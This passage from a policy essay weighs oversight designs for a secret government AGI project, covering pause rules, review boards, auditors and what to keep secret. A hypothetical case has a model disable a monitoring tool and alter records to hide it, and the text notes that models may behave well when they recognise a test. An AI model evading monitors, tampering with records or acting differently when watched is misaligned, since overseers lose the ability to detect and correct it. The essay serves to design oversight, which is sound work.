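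Its first element is a set of escalation channels. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list of dangerous ones. The reports would go to the project's leaders, its auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a US intelligence system for urgent warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

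Employees could also dispute a safety decision through a process like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel, ideally with no one from the employee's chain of command, reviews the disagreement. An intermediary could present the case to keep the employee anonymous. Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but AI risks are often hard to specify in advance. One proposal would instead protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

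The pause rules would let even a junior engineer stop a training run. The engineer might have to justify the decision to the auditors and risk monitors within an hour, and a credible threat would go to the project's board a few hours later. Letting junior engineers stop runs creates some risk of sabotage, but requiring senior approval for pauses longer than an hour should limit it.

Some pauses would be automatic. Before each major stage, such as starting to train a model or using it internally, work would stop until the technical team presented a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough, and a supermajority of the board voted to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody may be able to write a sound safety case for a very advanced model before training it, and concludes that pauses are likely.

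The board would consist of civilian technical experts, and Congress would give it binding authority over large training runs and specified internal uses. It would judge technical safety and leave military and diplomatic strategy to others. Separate auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check whether the project followed its rules and whether those rules worked. The risk monitors would estimate the risk but not decide how much of it to accept, so that pressure to proceed would be less likely to distort their estimates.

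### Comparison with the Safety Board

Hastings-Woodhouse borrows the Safety Board's appointment rules but wants a board with powers closer to those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. DOE can reject the Safety Board's advice and continue working, whereas the AGI project would need its board's approval first.

This difference would also change the effect of empty seats. When the Safety Board lost its quorum in 2025, oversight weakened and the plants kept running. If a law required the AGI board to approve training runs, the loss of its quorum should stop the next one. The President would then have a reason to fill the seats, but a President who feared losing a race with China might also press Congress to remove the requirement.

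Hastings-Woodhouse's plan is weaker on publication. It gives the board no duty to publish its findings, although reports from an inspector general could reach the public. Outsiders know about the fire-protection dispute in Nevada because the Safety Board published its letters. An AGI board with binding power but no public reports could make a bad decision without anyone outside the government learning of it.

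Deeks and Patel support another design, an independent expert board with access to classified information, perhaps modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs. Patel also notes that Congress has required the government to consider releasing important opinions of the secret surveillance court. The published opinions, though partly blacked out, helped the public understand programs that had long been hidden.

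Belfield describes a much narrower check. An auditor would send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data center, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was doing. This would protect secrets very well, but it could not show whether a declared model was safe.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would rely on evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Companies could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

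| Design | Access | Power to stop work | Who would receive the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Board | Broad legal right, though DOE has refused some requests | None | The public, except for protected details |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Equal to that of on-site contractors | Yes, over large training runs and specified internal uses | No duty to publish |
| Special inspector general | Records, subpoenas and whistleblowers | None | Congress, with a public version |
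| Board modeled on the privacy board | Classified information | None, if it copies that board | Government, with possible public reports |
| Kokotajlo's public reporting | Monitored use of models, without the weights | None | Everyone |
| Belfield's chip checks | Whether chips are in use | Government could halt undeclared runs | Auditors and the government |
| Evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill | The company and its models | None themselves; the government could block a model | Commerce Department |

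No design in the table combines full access, a power to stop work and a duty to publish. A legislature could combine them by requiring Hastings-Woodhouse's board to publish its unclassified findings, as the Safety Board does.

### Illustration: deciding what to keep secret

The following hypothetical rule sorts information by two questions. Would releasing the information help someone steal, copy or misuse the model? Would withholding it prevent a reviewer from judging whether the program is safe?

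The program publishes information that would not help a thief. It shows information that would help a thief only to cleared reviewers, and only if they need it. Most documents contain more than one kind of information, so the rule works better when applied to parts of a document than to the whole.

| Information | Would release help a thief? | Would withholding blind a reviewer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
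| Model weights | Yes, because they are the model | No, if the reviewer can run the model on the program's computers | Closed |
| Passwords and network keys | Yes | No | Closed |
| Results of security tests | Yes, because they reveal weak points | Yes | Cleared reviewers only |
| General capability scores | Very little | Yes | Public |
| Detailed answers from a weapons test | Yes | Yes | Cleared reviewers only |
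| Date, type and severity of an incident | Very little | Yes | Public |
| Full transcript of a break-in | Often | Yes | Cleared reviewers only |
| Main argument that a model is safe | Very little | Yes | Public |
| Examples of behavior that monitors missed | Yes, because they show how to avoid detection | Yes | Cleared reviewers only |

Capability scores are the most debatable entry. A rival that saw a high score could learn that a breakthrough was possible and work faster. Kokotajlo once opposed openness for this reason, but now expects rivals to race as hard as they can anyway. If he is wrong, the program might publish a broad rating first and the exact scores later.

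Facts that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. Hanford's contamination figures might have exposed its plutonium output. Similarly, the number of chips used in a training run and the run's length could together reveal how efficiently a laboratory trains its models. A cleared reviewer could judge whether a combination would reveal a secret. But if the program's managers had the final decision, they could hide almost any fact by claiming that it was dangerous in combination with others.

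The last row covers the kind of evidence about Anthropic's monitoring that METR saw and the public did not. A public report could at least state that such evidence exists and that reviewers have seen it.

### Illustration: one failed test

In a hypothetical case, a secret program is testing a new model when an engineer notices that the model has disabled a monitoring tool and altered the record to hide this. The program plans to start using the model for its own research the following week. Each obstacle below resembles one from the history of the nuclear weapons complex.

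In a self-regulated program, the report could stop at any of these points:

1. **The engineer.** The engineer might decide that the test was faulty and the event insignificant, as Savannah River employees did with some reactor events.
2. **The team leader.** The leader might repair the monitoring tool, repeat the test and never mention the first result.
3. **The safety office.** Its staff might agree that the problem was serious but lack the authority to delay the model.
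4. **The program director.** The director might accept the risk in order to meet the deadline.
5. **Congress.** A few members might receive a classified summary without the technical help to question it.

The public would learn nothing at any stage. Nobody would have to lie, because each person could make a defensible judgment with incomplete information.

Suppose the engineer, team leader, safety office and director each have an 80 percent chance of passing the report on. The chance that it gets past all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. If a separate route, such as direct access to the test records, also gives cleared reviewers an 80 percent chance of noticing the failure themselves, the chance that they learn of it rises to about 88 percent. The gain would be smaller if the same problem affected both routes, for example because the model had altered the only copy of the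 record.

In a program with cleared reviewers, the test system would send its results to a record that neither the model nor the managers could change. The engineer could stop the model immediately. Reviewers would see the original result even if the team repeated the test, and the board would have to approve the model before anyone used it for research. The program would publish a short account of the failure that left out the method the model had used.

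The report could still miss a problem or go unpublished. The engineers might not have run the right test, or the model might have behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested. Officials could refuse access, as DOE did to the Safety Board in 2026, or leave the board without enough members to vote. A classification officer could also withhold the public version. A legal deadline for publication would not remove these obstacles, but if it passed without a report, Congress and the public would know that something had gone wrong.

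### Reviewers as a leak risk

The main objection to all these arrangements is that every added reviewer could leak. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. A foreign intelligence service might consider an AI inspector a valuable target, because inspectors would see more of the program than most employees.

The added risk depends on the size of the program. If 2,000 people already have access and each is equally likely to leak, adding 20 reviewers raises the expected number of leaks by 1 percent. If a leak from a reviewer would do five times as much damage as one from anyone else, the expected damage rises by 5 percent. In a project with only 200 people, these increases would be 10 and 50 percent. The objection is therefore stronger for the small, sealed team that Aschenbrenner describes than for a large industrial program.

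A program can limit the damage by controlling what reviewers take away. Reviewers could test a model on supervised computers without being able to copy its weights, and different reviewers could examine different parts of the program. GAO's public findings on the withheld parts of the Green Run report show that outsiders can review secret material without disclosing it.

Kokotajlo also argues that secrecy would mainly keep the American public uninformed, since China would probably find out anyway. The Soviet Union knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. This is a good argument for disclosing that a capability exists or publishing the case for a model's safety, but not for relaxing protection of the weights, because knowing that a model exists is much less useful than having a copy.

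Past leaks are also a reason to doubt that a program could postpone safety work until it was well ahead. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose work Hatz discusses, argues that key ideas would leak even under security like that at wartime Los Alamos, leaving rivals close behind and little time for safety research. Excluding reviewers would not prevent such leaks, since insiders can be spies too. Klaus Fuchs, the best-known spy at Los Alamos, was a physicist working on the bomb. An AI program's own researchers would pose the same risk, and some of them would need much closer access to the weights than any inspector.
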